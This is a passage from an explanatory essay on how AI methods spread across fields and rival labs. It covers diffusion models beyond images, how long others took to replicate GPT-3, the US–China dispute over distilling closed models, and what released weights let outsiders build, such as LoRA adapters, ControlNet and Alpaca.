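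The transformer was invented to translate text, and by 2022 it was the standard design for language models. Most diffusion models still removed noise with a U-Net, an older design that processes an image at several scales. In December 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer that cuts a compressed image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. On a standard test with 256 × 256 pixel images, their model reached an FID of 2.27 (lower is better), compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model.

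Chi and colleagues tried both kinds of network in their robots, and the transformer did not always do better. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, in which the network received exact object positions, the transformer succeeded 87% of the time and the older design 30%. On the real T-shaped block, the older design succeeded 95% of the time and the transformer 65%. They recommend starting with the older design because it needs less tuning.

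By 2024 some researchers were combining diffusion models with language models. The *‘diffusion NN’ directory*, a reading list with dated entries on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes Transfusion, a single model that predicts the next word and generates images by diffusion.

In March 2025, OpenAI enabled GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to generate images itself. ChatGPT had previously passed such requests to DALL·E 3, a diffusion model. GPT-4o instead builds an image piece by piece, much as it writes a sentence. Google opened image generation in its Gemini 2.0 Flash model to developers the same month. OpenAI revealed too little about GPT-4o's size and training data for outsiders to tell how much of its improvement over DALL·E 3 came from the change of method.

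### The slow transfer to text

While some image generators were moving away from diffusion, researchers were trying to make it work for text. Language models normally write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on everything before it. A diffusion model could work on many tokens at once, so it could be much faster.

The first obstacle to applying diffusion to text was the noise. Adding 0.3 to a pixel makes it slightly brighter, but adding 0.3 to the word "cat" means nothing. Wang's *Diffusion Language Models* describes two solutions. One converts words into lists of numbers and adds noise to those. The other, which had become the main focus of research by 2025, replaces noise with masking. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens and the model learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills in some at each step.

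Filling several blanks at once creates a second problem, because the model picks the token for each blank independently of the others. Suppose two blanks should contain either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the model picks each word separately, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank at a time avoids this, but the model then loses its speed advantage. Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production* cites tests in which quality dropped sharply on realistic tasks as models filled more blanks per step.

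Adapting diffusion to text therefore took many more changes than adapting it to robot actions. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) covers several besides masking, including generating text in blocks so that its length can vary, correcting earlier mistakes, and distilling the model so that it needs fewer steps.

The first results were modest. LLaDA, an academic model from early 2025, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B, then a year and a half old, according to *Text Generation by Diffusion*. It did worse than the newer Llama 3 8B. Soon afterwards, the start-up Inception released two versions of Mercury Coder. The faster one wrote 1,109 tokens a second, compared with 59 for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, but both versions scored lower than the open-weight model DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite on all six coding tests. Comet reports that Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, also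 from 2025, matched its conventional counterpart at coding but was worse at reasoning and at languages other than English.

By late 2026 text diffusion had caught up with small, fast models. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, Mercury 2 answered in 1.7 seconds, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash took 14.4. Inception announced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Its *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and matches or outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. It also reports that Mercury 3 writes 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times as fast as those two models.

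However, Luna and Haiku are not their developers' strongest models. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) places Mercury 3 level with low- and middle-tier models, and *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as built for speed.

Google is pursuing the same advantage with DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model it released in June 2026. The model generates text up to four times faster, according to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* (2026). It works on 256 tokens at once, and Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026) calls it experimental. Six years after Ho and colleagues made diffusion work well for pictures, people still use it for text mainly to get answers quickly and cheaply.

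### Does abundant data decide where a method succeeds?

Irpan predicted where machine learning would advance by considering "how much human output you can get for your problem domain". Text, pictures, audio and video scored well because people had put enormous amounts of them online for free. Irpan placed protein folding in a different group, where people build datasets on purpose and the effort this takes limits their size. Irpan expected such datasets to produce some "cool things", but not to change basic beliefs about what AI can do.

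| Application | Data for the new task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pushing a block | 136 demonstrations recorded for the purpose | 95% success, against 20% for the best earlier method |
| Protein binders | Structures measured in laboratories | 19% of designs bound, about 100 times the earlier rate |
| Weather | 40 years of reconstructed global weather | Beat the leading ensemble on 97.4% of targets |
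| 3D objects | None, only an image model trained on captioned pictures | Correct shapes far more often than the earlier method |
| Text | Vast amounts of human writing | Level with small, fast models after about six years |

Proteins are a clear exception to a strict version of the rule. Laboratories produced the data at great effort, yet diffusion still brought a large improvement. But earlier attempts with diffusion had struggled, and RFdiffusion worked much better when it started from a network already trained on proteins. Transfer learning therefore offset some of the shortage of data. Poole and colleagues similarly used a model trained on pictures to make up for the lack of 3D data.

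In robotics, small datasets were enough for narrow tasks. Chi and colleagues used between 90 and 250 demonstrations for each of the four real-world tasks whose datasets they describe. Their best block-pushing robot learned to interpret camera images from its 136 demonstrations alone, and it outperformed versions that relied on vision networks trained on other data. But each robot learned one task in one setting, and so few demonstrations would be unlikely to teach a robot a broader job such as tidying a kitchen. Irpan's rule may still hold for robots that must handle unfamiliar objects and instructions.

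Weather data is abundant, but people did not write or draw it. GenCast learned from a reanalysis, in which a physics-based model combines past observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere, so a computer produced much of GenCast's training data. Irpan doubted that models could learn well from machine output, citing OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, whose developers removed machine-made transcripts from its training data. Training on machine output was less of a problem in weather, probably because real observations kept the reanalysis accurate.

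Text is the hardest case for using data supply to predict how quickly a method will spread. It had more human-made data than any other field, yet diffusion took years to become competitive there. The data did help language models, as Irpan's rule implies, but mostly those that write one token at a time. These models were already excellent and had years of investment behind them when diffusion arrived. Diffusion faced weaker competition in the block-pushing test, where the best existing method failed four times out of five.

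These cases suggest that data volume is more useful for predicting how general a model can become than for predicting whether a method will transfer. Diffusion improved results fastest where a problem had many good answers, averaging those answers gave a bad one, and existing methods were weak. It also helped if researchers could express the answers as numbers that could change slightly without ruining the answer.

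Irpan's rule has some support across science as a whole. *From inference to prediction* cites a study of the natural sciences which found that AI draws research towards topics already rich in data. But this pattern could partly reflect where scientists choose to use AI, since a researcher without data is unlikely to try it.

### How quickly methods cross fields

The dates of these cases give a rough idea of how fast the method spread. Ho and colleagues published their diffusion paper in June 2020. Poole and colleagues cite a diffusion model for sound from that September, three months later. DreamFusion appeared 27 months after the June paper, Diffusion Policy 33 months after it and GenCast 42. Counted from DALL·E 2 in April 2022, those last three gaps shrink to 5, 11 and 20 months. The shorter gaps are more relevant if people needed a striking demonstration and not only the method.

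Studies that count publications can cover far more research, but they measure speed less directly. *From inference to prediction* searched 4.9 million papers for 255 machine learning techniques and found two waves. Between 2015 and 2021, deep learning displaced older statistical methods in many fields. After 2022, researchers increasingly relied on commercial models they could not inspect. The first wave began about three years after a deep network won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012. Diffusion took a similar amount of time to reach robotics and weather.

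*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 in five areas of AI. It found that knowledge was spreading faster and that all five areas were drawing more on outside disciplines. Computer vision had the greatest academic influence. The study grouped papers into five-year periods, which are too long to show whether a method crosses fields in six months or in two years.

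A method can also reach a field without changing how most of its researchers work. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) analysed about 80 million papers in 20 fields. The share that engaged with AI grew roughly thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%. As AI spread through a field's journals, its AI papers became more like computer science papers and less like the field's other research.

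These figures leave out the transfers that failed. Researchers seldom publish a paper to report that a fashionable method did not work on their problem, and journal editors seldom want such papers. Irpan acknowledged this when predicting that diffusion would spread widely, noting that "you just see the successes". Irpan also guessed that for every five problems that proved harder than expected, one would prove easier. If only the easy one led to a paper, readers would see no failures, even though the method had succeeded on only one problem in six.

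Some failures become known when a later team succeeds and explains what went wrong before. For example, the weak early attempts at protein diffusion are known partly because Watson and colleagues described them. Fields where nobody has succeeded yet have no such account, so the average delay among known transfers is probably shorter than the delay to expect in a new field.

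## How teams reproduce an advance that its developer keeps closed

The image generators of 2022 appeared close together in time because researchers had already published most of the parts. Developers of large language models have often released less. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights, so outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

A rival that wants to build an equivalent model needs five things. It has to know that the result is possible, or it will have no reason to spend money on it. It needs the method, including many small settings that a paper may leave out. It needs people who have trained large models before and can work out why a training run is failing. It also needs data, and enough compute for the final training run and the experiments before it. Teams lack different things, so keeping the same information secret may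 stop a university but barely slow Google.

### How long it took to match GPT-3

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities follows GPT-3 and eight similar models, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, 7 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and the first comparable model whose weights outsiders could obtain.

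Both intervals depend on which dates one uses. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not announce it for another year, so comparing publication dates would put DeepMind about a year and a half behind OpenAI. OpenAI had also delayed announcing GPT-3. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training it in October 2019, which would put the two finished models about 14 months apart.

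OPT-175B only roughly matched GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 tests, which just met Cottier's threshold for a replication. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, but BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, followed soon afterwards.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million (likely range 5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
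| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, partly because its chips were up to six times as efficient. A full sixfold gain would cut OpenAI's cost from $12 million to $2 million, close to Meta's figure. Much of the saving may therefore have come from waiting two years for better hardware rather than from what OpenAI had published. Cottier also credits published research and free software with making the work technically easier.

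### What held the other teams back

According to Cottier, the main obstacle was compute, followed by a shortage of skilled people. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a likely range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company had built such a model by itself within two years of GPT-3's publication.

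Money could make up for some missing experience. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and hardware to copy GPT-3. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because the larger budget would have covered compute wasted on mistakes.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 with chips that the cloud computing company CoreWeave supplied for free. It produced GPT-NeoX-20B, which is about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Sid Black, one of the model's main developers, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only chips. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because a full-size run would probably have exposed problems the team had never faced.

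Cottier also ranked what made these projects easier or more likely. Publicity about GPT-3 came first, then sponsored compute, then free software for training large models. Sponsors gave small groups compute they could not have bought. French research agencies, for example, provided €3 million for BLOOM's training on a public supercomputer. In the Western cases Cottier studied, this help only brought groups to where the leaders had been in 2020.

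### Diffusion cascades

The free software was part of a process Cottier calls a diffusion cascade ("diffusion" again means spread). At first, one developer has a large closed model, and no other team has all the knowledge and resources needed to build a similar one. Other teams then release some of what is missing, such as a training program, a dataset, a smaller model or a paper on a single technical problem. Eventually another team can build a similar large model, even if the original developer has released nothing more.

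A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many chips that constantly exchange results. Software that does this without leaving most of the chips idle is difficult to write. OpenAI did not release or explain the software it used. The chip maker NVIDIA had published a program called Megatron-LM in 2019 for training smaller models, and in 2021 its researchers described how to extend it to thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI, the BLOOM project and the company AI21 Labs all used Megatron-LM. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to help, since people who train large models buy its chips.

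EleutherAI also released the Pile, a large collection of text it had assembled for its own models. EleutherAI failed to copy GPT-3, but Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, which it trained using part of the Pile. Stable Diffusion's developers also relied on other teams' releases, using OpenAI's CLIP to read captions and LAION's public collections of captioned images for training.

Cottier scored each kind of release out of 5 for how much it had helped. Software tools scored 5, details accumulated across many papers scored 4, and datasets and smaller models each scored 3. A smaller model is less useful than it might seem because developers were already publishing their network designs, and a team that wants the large model still has to train it from scratch.

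All nine developers published their hyperparameters, the settings that a team chooses before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. Publishing them spares other teams from finding good values by trial and error. Cottier estimates that full disclosure saves 8% of the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3, with a likely range of 1% to 20%. If suitable training code had been public, it would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. EleutherAI spent another four weeks on gaps in public data and data-processing code.

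These are one researcher's best guesses, and together they account for only a small part of the 23 months. They also apply mostly to followers. The leading companies already had their own training software, and Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more after the original model would speed up their next releases by no more than a month. A cascade therefore does more to increase the number of teams that can build existing models than to speed up the development of new ones.

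### Knowing that it can be done

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, so they did not need sponsors or free software. But Cottier argues that they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve as they grow. This is why publicity came first in the ranking.

Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to build larger models, but that DeepMind had already started scaling up its language models by then. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier weighed such comments against the earlier trend in training compute and guessed that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on large language models by six months, with a likely range of one to 18 months.

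OpenAI's paper attracted little public attention at first, and searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to OpenAI's service posted examples of what GPT-3 could do, including writing working software. By letting people use it, OpenAI showed the model's abilities to competitors as well as customers.

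*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and another runner did it within two months. Similarly, when one AI laboratory makes a breakthrough, others become convinced that they can do the same, and they put far more effort into it than they would have risked before.

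DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, at a competition in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, a network that came close to AlphaFold 2's performance. They had reached that level in about seven months, knowing only the outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked.

Teams trying to reproduce AlphaFold 2 knew that it compared the amino acid sequences of related proteins and predicted a three-dimensional shape directly from them. They also knew that it used attention, the central mechanism in transformers, and that one component handled a protein consistently however it was rotated. Epoch AI notes that they did not know the network's detailed design, the errors that training was meant to reduce, or the new training techniques.

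RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The missing details might explain the ten-point gap, but so might training compute, since RoseTTAFold used only about half as much by Epoch AI's rough estimate. The academics were already experts on the problem, so we can't tell how far they would have got without AlphaFold 2.

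The RoseTTAFold team could probably respond to AlphaFold 2 so quickly because its model needed little compute. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly one two-hundredth as much as GPT-3. A university team that learned the outline of AlphaFold 2 had enough compute to try its own version, but not enough to try its own GPT-3, even though the GPT-3 paper was much more detailed than that outline.

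Other companies also followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic was more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had already been working with o1 for months.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A company that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if they could learn everything they needed from their rivals.

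### Training on a closed model's answers

A team that cannot work out how a closed model was built can still distil it by sending it many questions or tasks and training its own model on the answers. "Distillation" originally referred only to training a model on the full set of probabilities that a stronger model assigns to possible outputs, and a paid service may not reveal that full set.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation may reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance several-fold. For example, if distillation cut the compute needed to a quarter, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40% of the leader's compute.

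The evidence for the estimate is patchy. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, the apparent saving was several-fold on a test of difficult science questions and far greater on a mathematics test. This gap suggests that any single test is a poor guide to the overall gain.

Broader comparisons give more modest figures, but they don't measure compute directly. Ai2's open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 trained it, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those requiring a lot of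 factual knowledge.

A team may not need much data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion in all. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would be 100 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000, an assumption Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why distillation would not let a company catch up completely. A small model cannot absorb all the knowledge in a much larger one. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse on everything else. To build a broadly capable reasoning model, a company probably also has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A stronger model's answers can give the company a better starting point, but it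 still needs the tasks, software and compute.

Distillation also requires access, so a rival cannot collect answers from a model that its developer has not released or has released only to selected customers. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could restrict access in this way to protect their most powerful models. They would lose revenue from other customers who might have paid to use them.

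### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American officials and companies had accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models long before the government published a detailed list. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation.

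In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this greatly reduced the time and money they needed to develop their own models. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

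The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If the accusation is true, that criticism is fair, because the $5.6 million covered only one step in a process that depended on another company's much larger investment.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but several of them did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. Even so, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. These errors do not disprove the accusation, but they make the list an unreliable guide to what went into the original R1.

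China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

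The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios praised its use in making smaller, more efficient models but objected to covert, large-scale distillation of proprietary American technology. The dispute is mainly about whether the Chinese companies had permission, how much they took and how much it helped them.

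It is hard to tell how much training on American models' output helped Chinese organisations. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show these organisations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to do it. That is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but a paper or patent may have little to do with a company's best model.

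US officials said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that outside researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. US agencies repeated the accusation in their September advisory. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can invent new methods and also train on a rival's answers.

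Outsiders sometimes look for signs of distillation in a model's writing. Each model overuses certain words and phrases, and two models that overuse similar ones may have a common source. One such analysis suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model could end up with another model's phrasing without its developer intending it. A much better test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, but only the accused companies could do that.

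Kratsios argued in April that abilities gained through distillation might not last, because American companies would get better at detecting and blocking it. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If those reports are right, a company's defences do little to slow its followers while a competitor sells access to an equally good model.

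### Two companies with the same kind of secret

Another company can independently make the same kind of discovery even if the first developer blocks distillation by not releasing its model and keeps its methods unpublished. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and say they are not an immediate threat to the public.

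Neither company had released the model it was testing, so neither could have distilled the other's. Yet both ended up with knowledge that each had strong reasons to guard. They are still withholding their methods, but they do not assume that this will stop others from gaining the same knowledge. The statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and urges everyone to move to newer cryptographic standards without the same weaknesses.

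This is probably a case of multiple discovery, but the companies have not revealed exactly when they made their discoveries or whether they found the same weaknesses. A rumour that one had succeeded could also have encouraged the other to look, as GPT-3 encouraged DeepMind. The two companies had similar resources, so the case gives little evidence of how soon a much poorer laboratory could do the same.

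Cottier judged independent discovery unimportant for GPT-3, guessing that another developer would have needed six months to reach a similar result if OpenAI had published nothing. In 2020 few companies were willing to spend as much on a language model as OpenAI did. As more companies have comparable models, staff and computers, independent discovery becomes more likely and secrecy protects a lead for less time.

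### What secrecy and delay can slow

OpenAI published GPT-3's method but withheld its weights. Researchers who wanted to run a model like GPT-3 on their own machines, and could not afford to train one, had to wait about two years. DeepMind trained a better model within months without needing the weights. Cottier concludes that GPT-3 spread slowly because training was very expensive and the weights were closed. If training had been cheap, withholding the weights would have done little to stop other teams from reproducing the model, and OpenAI would have needed to keep the method secret too.

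Some safety-minded researchers argued that OpenAI had protected the wrong information, because the GPT-3 paper showed every well-funded competitor that larger models were worth building. Keeping GPT-3's existence secret might have slowed those competitors more than withholding the weights did. Cottier's rough estimate of this delay is six months for DeepMind and Google.

Companies have also delayed publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep powerful models from becoming widely available too soon. Cottier believes that both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but did not calculate by how much.

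Delaying publication by four months would normally slow a rival by four months at most. It slows the rival by less if staff at the two companies talk to each other, or if the rival would soon have made the discovery anyway. One OpenAI employee described the GPT-3 delay as something the company could do for safety but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count." Waiting is also stressful for researchers, who may lose the credit if someone else publishes first.

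All these estimates concern one family of models between 2020 and 2022, and Cottier warns that many of the figures could be several times too high or too low. Cottier also gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less in future. OpenAI has not disclosed the size or training data of GPT-4o, which fits that prediction.

A few months of secrecy can still be valuable if someone uses the time. Anthropic and OpenAI say that finding cryptographic weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and both companies have moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. For that purpose, they need to keep their methods secret only until enough of the internet has replaced its vulnerable systems too.

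## What released weights let other people do

Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute to build a rough equivalent of GPT-3. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can download the model and start changing it the same day, without having to rebuild it. How much a release speeds up progress depends on whether these people only use the model or also discover things that improve later models.

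### What a download allows

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five properties of open-weight models. More people can obtain them, customise them and run them on their own machines, but the developer cannot withdraw them and can rarely see how people use them. These properties are hard to separate, because running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to the developer and also prevents the developer from seeing a fraudster use it.

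Unlike a customer of a paid service, someone who has a model's weights can watch the numbers inside the network as it answers a question, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires this access. Other research needs a model without its developer's filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that used a model to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

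Some paid services offer fine-tuning, but the provider chooses the methods, the price and the limits. Someone with the weights can change the model by any method. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which is small enough for a laptop. Pruning removes weights that contribute little.

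People can also merge models. If one group fine-tunes a model for medicine and another fine-tunes a copy of the same model for French, a third group can average the two sets of weights, and the result sometimes keeps both skills. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that merging could let open-weight developers benefit from many people's improvements, as open source software projects do. This might partly make up for the fact that open-weight developers, unlike developers of closed models, generally cannot learn from their users' conversations.

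### Changing a large model cheaply

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. A copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and fine-tuning it this way required 1.2 terabytes of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, which needs much less memory and storage. They worked at Microsoft and could test it on GPT-3, whose weights the public could not download.

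A layer of a neural network stores many of its weights in a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. LoRA leaves this grid unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

new weights = original weights + B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying them produces a grid the same size as the original. In a small example, let B be a column containing 1, 2 and 3, and let A be a row containing 4, 5 and 6. Their product has nine values:

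| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| **3** | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Six numbers determine all nine values, but every row is a multiple of the same row, so this correction can represent only some changes. The width of B, which equals the height of A, is called the rank, and here it is 1. At rank 8, each row of the correction is a mixture of the same eight patterns.

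The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the counts are:

- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values
- rank-8 correction: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 values

Training therefore adjusts only 0.4% as many numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is also zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can permanently add the correction to the original weights, so the model runs as fast as it did before training.

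Earlier research had found that trained models can learn new tasks well even when training can change them in only a small number of independent ways. Hu and colleagues suspected that the correction to each matrix could be similarly simple, and their results support this. They adapted a model with 1.5 billion weights by training only 4.7 million values, and it averaged 91.3 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 91.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough on some tasks, even though the matrices were 12,288 values wide.

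LoRA saves much more storage than computing time. It reduced the file for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Training became only about 25% faster, because the whole network still had to process every example. The small file is useless without the original model, but people who have that model can easily exchange adaptations.

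*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of ready-made LoRA files on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *AILoRA* (2025) still ranked LoRA among the most widely adopted ways to fine-tune a small part of a model, four years after the method appeared.

### What outsiders built on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer. Within weeks of its release, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* that developers were already building it into their own drawing tools.

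One early addition came from Google, which had kept its own image model closed. In August 2022, researchers at Google and Boston University published DreamBooth, a way to teach an image generator about a particular person, animal or object from three to five photographs. To teach it about their dog, a user pairs the photographs with a caption containing a rare word, such as "a sks dog", and fine-tunes the model until it associates that word with that dog. The training also includes pictures of other dogs that the model generated, so that it does not draw every dog the same way.

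The DreamBooth team demonstrated its method on Imagen, but within weeks independent programmers had adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists needed both Google's method and the weights Stability AI had released.

Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published ControlNet in February 2023. The exact position of a dancer's arms is hard to specify in a caption, so ControlNet lets the user also supply a sketch, an outline or a stick figure. It freezes Stable Diffusion's weights, makes a trainable copy of part of the network, and trains the copy to use the extra picture. New layers connect the copy to the original. Like LoRA's correction, these layers start at zero, so the model's output is unchanged when training begins. ControlNet could not have been built on a service that only accepts captions and returns pictures, because it feeds signals into the middle of the network.

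Both projects added abilities that the image generator's original developers had not provided, without having to train a generator from scratch. Other people could then use the additions together.

### What outsiders built on LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models. The company gave the weights to approved researchers under a licence that prohibited commercial use, but within about a week someone had shared the weights on a public file-sharing network. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers can hardly enforce limits on who uses released weights.

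In mid-March, a Stanford team presented Alpaca, which they made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. They trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. In a blind comparison, five of the team's students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test consisted mostly of short, everyday requests, so it did not show that a small model knew as much as a large one. Within days, a volunteer used LoRA to produce a similar model on a single consumer graphics card.

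Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid to pre-train LLaMA, and OpenAI had already paid to develop the model that wrote its training examples. The Stanford team combined distillation from OpenAI's closed model with fine-tuning of Meta's open one.

More specialised models followed. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), an economics paper on why companies release models, gives two LLaMA-based examples, MathCoder for mathematics and WizardCoder for programming. OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of the original LLaMA models in both subjects. The two specialised models came close to GPT-4 or slightly surpassed it on one test in each subject, according to their own documentation. Meta released the next generation, LLaMA 2, in July 2023 with a licence that allowed commercial use, and later reported more than 30 million downloads of LLaMA-based models from Hugging Face.

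### Did LLaMA's release increase research?

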